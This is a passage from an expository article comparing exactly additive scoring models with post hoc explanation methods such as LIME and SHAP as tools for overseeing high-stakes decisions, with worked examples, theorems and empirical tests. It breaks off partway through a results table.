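# Exactly additive scoring models and post hoc explanations as tools for oversight

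## Additive scores, post hoc explanations and what an overseer needs

Hospitals, banks and courts use statistical models to score people for the risk of death, loan default or a new arrest. Some of these are additive scoring models, which are simple enough to read. An additive model gives each feature of a case (age, blood pressure, number of past arrests) its own contribution and adds the contributions up, so anyone who has the list of contributions has the whole computation. Other models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, mix the features in ways that nobody can follow by reading. For these black-box models, researchers have developed post hoc explanations, methods that take a finished model and estimate how much each feature mattered to its output. Both kinds of result can be shown as the same bar chart of positive and negative values, but the bars are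 the computation itself for an additive model and only estimates for a black-box model. This difference matters to the people who have to answer for a system's decisions.

### The additive form

An additive scorer has the form

g(score) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The score is the model's prediction, for example a probability of death. Each x is the value of one feature, and each f is a shape function, the curve that turns that value into a contribution. The intercept b is the starting point before any contributions are added. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add. For a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves the prediction unchanged. A probability p has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions can fall outside that range, so for yes-or-no outcomes g converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

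Separate curves cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together. For example, cancer may raise the risk of death more in young patients than in old ones. The model then needs an interaction term, f(age, cancer), which a person reads from a heat map instead of a line graph, but the total is still an exact sum of the terms.

*DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) points out that a constant can move between curves. For example, adding 1 to every value of the age curve and subtracting 1 from every value of the blood pressure curve changes both graphs but no predictions. Software normally removes this ambiguity by setting each curve's average over the training data to zero. A contribution of +0.9 then means 0.9 more than that feature's average contribution.

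The most rigid additive models are points-based risk scores, which *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes as often small enough to memorise or fit on an index card. An expert panel drew up one of them, CHADS₂, to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. In the version reproduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), one point corresponds to a risk of 2.8% and five points to 12.5%. That paper also presents a method for learning such small whole-number scores from data.

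A linear model allows any coefficient, but every shape function is still a straight line, so ten more years of age add the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) allows each shape function to be a curve. Statisticians traditionally fitted these curves with smooth splines, which tend to miss sudden jumps in real data. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) of Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, builds each curve from many small decision trees instead. Training cycles through the features one at a time, adjusting each curve very slightly on each pass, and can then add pairwise interaction terms that it detects automatically. An EBM may contain millions of trees, but nobody has to read them, because the trees for each feature add up to a single curve that works as a lookup table.

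Neural additive models use a separate neural network for each feature and train all the networks together. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress in *Neural Additive Models* that the plotted curves, one for each feature, describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. A more recent design, *Neural Additive Experts* (2026), gives each feature several small predictors and a gate that mixes them according to context. This makes the model more flexible, but a feature's contribution can now depend on the other features, so a single curve no longer describes it.

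### A worked example

Take an invented model for the risk of death, and a patient whose terms are as follows.

| Term | Contribution in log-odds | Running sum | Risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Age | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Blood pressure | +0.6 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −1.9 | 13.0% |

The sum is −1.9, which gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or 13.0%. Without the asthma term, the sum is −1.5 and the risk is 18.2%. The asthma term lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for every patient with asthma, regardless of the order in which one adds the terms.

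The changes in risk in the last column, by contrast, depend on the patient's other terms and the order in which the terms are added. Asthma lowers this patient's risk by 5.2 percentage points. For a patient whose age and blood pressure contribute nothing, the same −0.4 lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.2%, which is 1.5 points. Age adds 6.2 points if it comes first, as in the table, and 7.3 if it comes last. The asthma term multiplies the odds by 0.67 in every case.

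So the model is exactly additive in a unit that few patients or loan applicants have ever used. If a feature's contribution is converted into percentages, its size depends partly on the rest of the case. Van Ness and colleagues treat this as a real defect. They add that recalibrating a finished additive model makes the defect worse by adding another nonlinear step between the sum and the prediction.

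### Explaining a finished model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on one case at a time. Suppose a classifier has labelled an email. LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a small linear model, limited to a few words, to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation, and they describe the classifier's behaviour only on inputs close to that email. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the linear model can be fitted to the classifier's probabilities or to its log-odds, and the coefficients refer to changes in whichever is used. The same classifier and email can therefore yield two sets of numbers with different meanings.

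*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the features one by one, measuring how much each changes the expected prediction. Suppose the average is 10%, and the expected prediction is 16% given age alone, 12% given blood pressure alone, and 30% given both. If age is added first, it contributes 6 percentage points and blood pressure contributes 14. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes 2 and age contributes 18. SHAP averages over the orders and reports 12 points for age and 8 for blood pressure.

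These add up exactly to the 20 points between the average and the prediction, whatever the model's internal structure, so a chart whose bars sum correctly is not evidence that the model is additive. In this example, most of the rise comes from the interaction between age and blood pressure, but a reader cannot tell this from the 12 or the 8.

With many features there are too many combinations to evaluate, so software estimates the attributions, often by assuming that the features are independent. Someone also has to choose how to represent an unknown feature. One option is to fill it in with values from the whole dataset, and another is to use only values that fit the features already revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options agree only when the features are independent, and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

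Partial dependence describes the model as a whole. To plot the effect of age, one sets everybody in the dataset to age 40, averages the predictions, and repeats this for every other age. The method is easy to understand, but the handbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes two known problems. When features are correlated, the averages include unrealistic cases, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. And if a feature raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the other half, the plot can be flat.

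For images, the usual tool is a gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast the score for a class changes as each pixel changes, and drew the most sensitive pixels brightest. This approximates the network with a linear model that is accurate only very near the image being explained. Grad-CAM, a later variant described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), applies the same idea to a late layer of the network. It averages the gradients for each channel of that layer, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. The resulting heat map is coarser but less noisy.

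### Faithful to the model, true of the world

An explanation can fail in two ways. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is usually called faithfulness.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. Many American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through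 those correlations. A model that imitates a black box can reproduce most of its outputs while relying on a feature that is not an input to the black box.

An additive scorer cannot go wrong like that, but it can be perfectly faithful and still mistaken about medicine. The −0.4 for asthma in the invented model is exactly what the model computes, and a doctor should distrust it at once, since asthma is a lung disease (a real pneumonia model learned the same pattern). The engineering paper *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly cautions that EBMs' explanations are transparent but expert knowledge may not justify them. Faithfulness lets someone who knows the subject see such an error, but does not prevent it.

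An exactly additive score can also be hard to understand. Agarwal and colleagues concede that additive models are interpretable only if their features are, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a sum with hundreds or thousands of significant terms.

### Who oversees, and what they have to do

The people who oversee a scoring system differ a good deal in what they can see. Its developer has the code and the training data and can retrain the model. An outside auditor may only be able to submit cases and look at the outputs. A regulator has to judge many systems against one rule. Professional users, such as doctors, loan officers and judges, have one case in front of them and little time. The person affected by the decision often sees only the result and any reasons given with it.

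Overseers have four tasks between them. The first is to find faults, such as a model relying on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the data for a reason unrelated to what the model should judge. Test accuracy will not reveal this fault if the test data contain the same correlation.

Predicting a model's behaviour on new cases is a stricter requirement. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) proposes defining a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in a feature will change the output. An overseer can read this change off the curve of a shape function, but a SHAP value applies to a single case and may not hold for the next.

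To contest a single decision, a person has to find the wrong input or the wrong rule behind it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. Rudin observes that if 1% of entries had a typing error, more than half of all surveys would contain at least one mistake (73% for 130 independent entries). A defendant who cannot see how the entries affect the score cannot know which mistakes mattered. Similarly, a judge using a closed model may not realise that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

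The last task is to correct the fault without causing damage elsewhere in the model. In an additive scorer, an expert can set a term to zero or redraw its curve. A post hoc explanation has no comparable part to edit, so the developer has to change the data or the training and then check the model again.

The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight already covers some of this. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not specify what form the model must take. The EU has postponed the deadline for the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

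### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, which for her include short rule lists as well as additive scores. She reasons that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user does not know which cases fall in the other 10%, and anyone looking for faults has two models to check. She also disputes that accuracy requires a black box, since she finds little difference between complex and simple methods on structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. She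 suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She grants that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies earn money from secrecy. However, her argument about fidelity shows only that every explanation leaves something out, and an overseer with a narrow question may not need what is missing.

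The case for post hoc explanations starts with problems where a complex model is better. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but they hold that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and they offer their method for those models. Murdoch and colleagues also find post hoc methods most useful where the underlying relationship is too complex for a simple model to capture. A method that works on any model also lets a developer compare very different candidates and keep the same tools after switching to a better one. And a partial explanation can be enough to find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a piece of the message header that appeared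 almost only in the atheism group. Even Rudin accepts that explaining a black box would have exposed a neural network that picked up the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays. The two sides still disagree about how much accuracy an additive model loses on a given problem, and how often an approximate explanation misleads someone carrying out one of the four tasks.

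## What can be proved about exact decomposition and attribution

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute, because additive models and the main attribution methods have exact definitions. In an additive model, if a feature has its own shape function f and appears in no interaction term, then changing its value from a to b changes the score by f(b) − f(a), whatever the other features are. This guarantee holds for every possible case, including cases unlike any in the training data. An interaction term depends on two features, but it is still a fixed function of those two. Attributions carry no such guarantee, as a model with two inputs can show.

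### A model that multiplies two features

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model be f = x₁·x₂. The output is 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

In the case (1, 1), if SHAP adds x₁ first, the expected output rises by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, because x₂ is still unknown and equals 1 half the time. If SHAP adds x₁ second, the output rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The share of x₁ is the average of these increases, 0.375. In the case (1, 0), adding x₁ first also contributes 0.25, but adding it second contributes nothing, because x₂ = 0 has fixed the output at 0. The share of x₁ is now 0.125, although neither the model nor the value of x₁ has changed.

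| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP share of x₁ | SHAP share of x₂ | Best additive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

In every row the shares add up to the output minus 0.25, as they should. But 0.375 is not a fixed part of the model that an overseer could carry over to the next case. The row (1, 0) could also mislead someone contesting a decision, because x₁ has a positive share there even though switching it to 0 would not change the output.

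The last column shows ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, which has the smallest mean squared error from f of all additive formulas. It misses by 0.25 in every row, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the output is 0.1875, so the formula reproduces two thirds of it. It also returns −0.25 for a product that can never be negative.

### The best additive summary of a model

The two curves in that summary are partial dependence curves. Setting x₁ to 1 in every case gives an average output of 0.5, and setting it to 0 gives 0. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the features are mutually independent and the model's output has finite variance, then the average output plus the centred partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation to the model.

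The proof relies on a classical decomposition. If the features are independent, any model can be written as the sum of an average, a main effect for each feature, and interaction terms for pairs, triples and larger groups. One can choose the terms so that each interaction term averages to zero when any one of its features is held fixed and the others vary. Each interaction term is then uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, so no sum of single-feature curves can capture any of it. The best additive approximation therefore keeps only the average and the main effects, and under independence each main effect is the feature's centred partial dependence curve.

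The missing third in the example is therefore a property of the model, and better plotting would not recover it. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a black box through single-feature curves gives up the same information as fitting an additive model from the start. But the black box still uses the interactions in its decisions, and a reader of the curves cannot see them.

The theorem fails when features are dependent. Suppose the model is again x₁·x₂, but both features now vary symmetrically around zero. The partial dependence curve for x₁ multiplies each value of x₁ by the average of x₂, which is zero, so the curve is flat, and the curve for x₂ is flat for the same reason. If the features are independent, flat curves are correct, because no additive summary can capture any of this product. But if x₂ always equals x₁, the output on real data is x₁², which a single curve would reproduce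 perfectly. The partial dependence curves are still flat because they average over combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2.

Under independence, no additive explanation can explain more than the additive share of the variance. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt models from their explanations on real data, methods other than partial dependence exceeded this limit in 48% of the combinations of dataset, model and method. They suggest checking for dependence by refitting the weights on the partial dependence curves by least squares, which takes little computation. Under independence, weights of 1 are already optimal, so a clear improvement on new data is a sign of dependence, provided that the curves are well estimated.

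### When SHAP recovers an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out how Shapley values relate to GAMs. Any model is a GAM if one allows interaction terms of every size, but there are many ways to write it as one. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of representing unknown features in SHAP picks out exactly one of these decompositions, which they call the Shapley-GAM. The Shapley value of feature i is then

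φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (sum of the pairwise terms that include i) + ⅓ (sum of the three-way terms that include i) + …

SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. In the product example, the main effect of x₁ = 1 is +0.25, and the interaction term is +0.25 at (1, 1) and −0.25 at (1, 0). Adding half the interaction to the main effect gives 0.375 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (1, 0), as before.

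If the model has no interaction terms, only fᵢ remains, and SHAP returns the value of the shape function. When features are correlated, the result can depend on how SHAP fills in unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole dataset and recovers a GAM exactly, however strongly the features are correlated. Observational SHAP uses only values that fit the known features, and is guaranteed to recover the GAM only if the features are independent. A model with pairwise terms needs an extended version of SHAP that also reports attributions for pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg also tried the default SHAP software on a GAM trained on travel data, and its estimates fell almost exactly on the model's own curve.

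For yes-or-no outcomes, the guarantee applies to log-odds but not to probabilities.

Observational SHAP can give shares that differ from the model's own terms, even when the model is a simple sum. For the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, it gives x₁ a share of (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the shares are 1.4 and −0.4, while the model's own terms are 1 and 0.

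The formula explains why a feature's share in a black box does not reveal how much of it comes from interactions, which can even cancel the main effect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. In the case (1, 1), x₁ alone settles the output and x₂ makes no difference, yet SHAP gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of 0.25. The share of x₁ is 0 because its main effect (+0.25) and its half of the interaction (−0.25) cancel out.

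Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP scores are flawed, and they favour attributions based on which sets of features suffice to fix the prediction. The zero score is still correct as a measure of average changes in an expected output, which is what SHAP computes. But an applicant who has just been refused is more likely to want to know what decided their case, and the zero is a poor answer to that.

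### Attributions and behaviour near a case

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates a network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained, have both properties. For any such method and a moderately rich class of models, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

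Two invented models with a single feature show the mechanism. The feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the case to be explained has the value 0.75. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B outputs 0.25 when the feature is below 0.5, and 1.5 minus the feature from 0.5 up. Both models average 0.5 and output 0.75 for this case, so a complete method with the average as its baseline must give the feature a share of +0.25 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The share depends on outputs far from the case because the average includes them, and a flexible model can combine almost any behaviour far from the case with almost any behaviour near it.

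Both of these models are additive because each has only one feature. In both, SHAP correctly reports the height of the shape function at 0.75, but that height does not reveal the slope. A bar chart of one applicant's contributions from an additive scorer has the same limitation. With the scorer, a reader can overcome it by looking at the whole curve, which a black box does not have.

The theorem applies only to model classes, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough for behaviour far from an input to vary independently of behaviour near it. It does not cover linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere. Even where the theorem applies, gradients remain a guide to the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative for many of the models that people train. Anyone who can run the model can still test a feature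 by changing it and comparing the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and find that repeated evaluation of the model can then do better than more complex attribution methods. An outside auditor who can submit cases can do this without seeing the model's code.

### Correlated features and competing models

The data do not always determine how an additive model should weight its inputs. Suppose a hospital records the same laboratory result in two columns, so that x₁ = x₂ for every patient. The models 2·x₁, 2·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions on all the data. Each model's terms are exactly what it computes, but the three models attribute the predictions to the columns differently. More data with the same duplication cannot distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the training algorithm. The lasso, a linear method that penalises the total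 absolute size of the coefficients, tends to keep one column and drop the other. A penalty on squared coefficients splits the weight equally.

The choice of model starts to matter when the columns differ. If a clerk mistypes x₁, the first model doubles the error, the second ignores it and the third counts it once. An expert who deletes the x₁ term removes everything, nothing or half, respectively.

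SHAP does not resolve this. Interventional SHAP reproduces each model's own terms, while observational SHAP splits the credit equally in all three models, even when a model never uses one of the columns. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS has a similar problem, because race helped predict the scores but may not have influenced them directly.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. They ask for three properties:

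- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- A stable ranking stays the same when one retrains the model.
- A complete ranking places every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The models 2·x₁ and 2·x₂ are such a pair. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say x₁. Stability requires x₁ to rank higher for both models, but faithfulness to 2·x₂ requires x₂ to rank higher, which is a contradiction. A proof assistant has checked the argument.

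The proof does not depend on the explanation being post hoc, so the theorem also applies to importance rankings read directly from an additive scorer. Caraker and colleagues count the lasso as an extreme case because it assigns all the importance to one feature in a correlated group.

One can avoid the problem by allowing ties, or by averaging the attributions over many retrained models (Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25), which brings interchangeable features close to a tie. The problem also disappears if the features are uncorrelated, or if training always produces the same model. An overseer who only wants to know what the deployed model does can give up stability, since the theorem does not prevent a ranking from being faithful to one model. Giving up stability is harder for a lender that reports the main reason for a refusal, because retraining can change the reason it reports.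 Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated features that could each rank first in about half of all retrainings.

In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions. Their estimates of how unequally a model divides credit between correlated features are less reliable. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, their idealised formula predicts that the dominant feature gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other, but in their experiments the ratio was 1.99 with single-split trees and 1.30 with trees of depth 3.

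Confidence intervals help with only part of this. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) modifies the EBM to average its trees instead of summing them, which allows an interval to be put around each shape function. The interval shows how much the curve might change with a new dataset. The theory assumes that the true relationship is additive and that every combination of feature values has at least some minimum probability density. Duplicated columns violate the second assumption, because combinations with x₁ ≠ x₂ never occur. The intervals therefore measure sampling error but cannot justify a division of credit between features that never vary separately.

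### Main effects and interaction terms

Even a single fixed model can have more than one decomposition once it includes interactions. The product of two 0-or-1 features can also be written as

x₁·x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

Both sides are the same model, but the left has only an interaction term, so a plot of x₁ alone would be flat, while the right gives x₁ its own rising curve. Setting each curve's average to zero removes the ambiguity about constants but does not resolve this difference, because a flat curve at zero already satisfies the rule.

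The usual convention, functional ANOVA, requires each interaction term to average to zero over each of its features, so that anything a single curve can express goes into the main effects. If the features are independent and each takes its two values equally often, this gives the right-hand side. But the averages, and therefore the curves, depend on the population. If x₂ equals 1 in 90% of cases, the curve for x₁ rises by 0.9 instead of 0.5, and if x₂ equals 1 in 10% of cases, it rises by 0.1. Two hospitals with different patient populations could therefore publish different age curves for the same software.

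Bordt and von Luxburg show that every decomposition of a model corresponds to one way of representing unknown features in SHAP, and vice versa. Choosing a convention for decomposing a GAM with interactions therefore amounts to choosing a version of Shapley values. Additive scorers with pairwise terms require the same choice that critics often object to in SHAP. The choice doesn't change the total score or the combined effect of the two features in a pairwise term.

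### Models that agree on the answer

The class of model also affects explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared how SHAP ranked the features for each pair of models on the test cases where all five predicted the same label (68.3% on average). In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and a logistic regression.

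The disagreements often involved the most prominent features. Among COMPAS defendants whom both types of model predicted to be high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions for the boosted trees and age for the logistic regression. In income predictions from census data, sex was consistently among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the boosted trees. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from two models that made the same prediction.

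Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that if the true relationship contains an interaction, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement does not vanish as the dataset grows, because trees can represent the interaction and a linear model cannot. He adds that the gap is zero when the true relationship is purely additive. This seems too strong, since trees can also fit a curved main effect that a linear model cannot.

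These models were only roughly equal in accuracy, with averages ranging from 0.792 for the logistic regression to 0.827 for XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree models. Two models can also predict the same label with quite different probabilities. Because the models compute different functions, faithful explanations of them should differ. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against SHAP as a description of a model, but better evidence against treating any one model's attributions as facts about the defendants or the labour market. The same caution applies to an additive scorer, although the study did not include a GAM with flexible curves and so cannot show how far an EBM would disagree with boosted trees.

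### Questions about a GAM that are hard to compute

Some questions about a model are hard to answer even with its whole formula. A person contesting a decision might want to know the smallest set of features that settles it, meaning that the decision would stand whatever values the other features took. For a GAM, this set is simple to find. Suppose a lender approves loans with a score of at least 0, and an applicant has contributions of +1.0 for income, +0.5 for debt and +0.2 for account age, with no intercept. The lowest possible contributions from these features are −1.5, −0.5 and −0.3. If income stays fixed and the other two take their worst values, the score is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so income alone settles the approval. With more features, the procedure is to rank them by how far their contributions could fall, starting with the largest drop, and fix them in that order until the lowest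 possible score still passes.

The procedure needs the lowest point of each curve, which can be hard to find. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classifies several such questions by the kind of input and the kind of curve. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The other labels are classes of problems for which no polynomial-time method exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP.

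| Question | Few possible values per feature, any type of curve | Many or continuous values, spline curves | Many or continuous values, neural or boosted-tree curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of features that settles the decision | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Fewest features whose change could reverse the decision | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Whether a feature can ever affect the decision | coNP-complete | Easy if continuous, otherwise coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
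| SHAP values for a numerical score | Easy | Easy | #P-complete |
| SHAP values for a yes-or-no decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These are worst-case results, and some of them matter less in practice than one would expect from the labels. For EBMs, Fang and colleagues note that software usually sorts each feature into at most 255 or 511 bins. One can then read the lowest point of a curve from a short table, so most fitted EBMs are easy cases. Bassan and colleagues also find that explanations are often easier to compute for additive models than for ordinary neural networks or tree ensembles, though not for every question.

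The case in the last row is hard even for splines because a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Contributions to the score add up, but each feature's effect on the yes-or-no output depends on how close the other features bring the total to the threshold. When each feature has only a few possible values, rounding the model's weights to limited precision makes these SHAP values feasible to compute again.

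Checking whether a feature can ever affect the decision is hard for a similar reason. A feature with a flat curve clearly has no effect. But if age changes the score by at most 0.1, it can change a decision only if some combination of the other features puts the total within 0.1 of the threshold. With many features, there may be too many combinations to check.

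## Tests of post hoc explanations against models whose workings are known

Proofs show when an attribution method must recover an additive model, but not how large the method's errors are in practice. Researchers measure those errors by running the method on a model whose true contributions they know. Additive scoring models suit this test because their terms are the true contributions. The method submits cases and observes the outputs, as it would with a black box, and the researchers then compare its attributions with the model's terms.

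Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, contrast this design with two weaker ones. In some studies, researchers compare an explanation with what people marked as important, such as the outline of a dog in a photograph. If the model relied on the grass, a faithful explanation would fail the test. In other studies, researchers build a dataset in which certain features determine the label, and assume that an accurate model uses those features as intended. But the model is still a black box, and it may reach the same answers in another way.

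### A heart-attack model as the answer key

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an audit of screening models. They trained ten classifiers on a 2022 US health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify people who reported having had a heart attack. One was an EBM, which was about as accurate as the others. They took the EBM's own ranking of features by overall importance as the truth and checked how well three explainers reproduced it.

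KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works on any model, by sampling combinations of features. TreeSHAP works only on tree ensembles and calculates the features' shares from the trees. The audit compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the fraction of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the fraction in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs agree and −1 for reversed rankings.

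| Explainer | Model explained | Samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (if no ties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | EBM | Any number tested | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

The audit also compared the ten most important features on each list using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. LIME scored 0.45, which means it found about six of the ten. Two lists of ten that share six features contain 14 different features, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe LIME's score as getting roughly half of the top ten wrong, which slightly overstates the error.

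They conclude that stakes high enough to justify an explanation also justify "models whose explanations are identities rather than estimates". The results support this less firmly than the wording suggests, because TreeSHAP's 0.884 comes from XGBoost, a different model from the EBM that supplied the ground truth. The two models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99, but their rankings may still differ. TreeSHAP does not estimate its shares by sampling, so much of the gap between 0.884 and 1 may be a real difference between the models. The audit ran LIME on the EBM itself to avoid this problem.

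The KernelSHAP result is also hard to interpret because the audit never defines "explanation sample size". If it means the number of respondents explained, 25 people are too few to estimate a population average, and even their exact contributions would give only a rough ranking. The rise from 0.724 to 0.870 could then have little to do with KernelSHAP.

LIME may also have been at a disadvantage because the audit gave it categories coded as whole numbers. The codes for the respondent's state, for example, have no meaningful order, so if LIME treated them as quantities, it was fitting a slope to an arbitrary list. The EBM's own ranking also depends partly on the convention for counting pairwise terms. Sex, for instance, acts partly through pairwise terms with age, general health and smoking.

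A larger limitation is that a global ranking reveals little about single decisions. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score of half the respondents and subtracts 1 from the score of the others. An explainer that reversed the sign for every person would still report the correct average size and match the true ranking, but it would tell someone contesting a decision that the feature had raised their score when it had lowered it, or the reverse.

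### Errors in single cases

Earlier tests, such as the one in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), compared estimated contributions with the true ones case by case. That paper tested LIME, SHAP and one other method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds are a sum over features.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, extended the idea to models with interactions. They generated 2,000 random formulas, such as x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, and tested whether five explainers could recover the terms. Most explainers give one number per feature and none for interactions, so the test groups features that share a term and compares totals. For the product x₁·x₂, it would check only the sum of the two features' shares. This is lenient, because an explainer can divide an interaction between features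 in any way and still score perfectly.

Even so, the errors of all five explainers grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP did best and produced explanations for 91% of the formulas. LIME produced them for 39%, often failing because it submitted inputs for which the formula had no valid value. As the number of features rose, the formulas LIME could still handle were the simpler ones, so its results seemed to improve.

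Carmichael and Scheirer then trained GAMs and additive neural networks on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. The distance is 0 if the two vectors of contributions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
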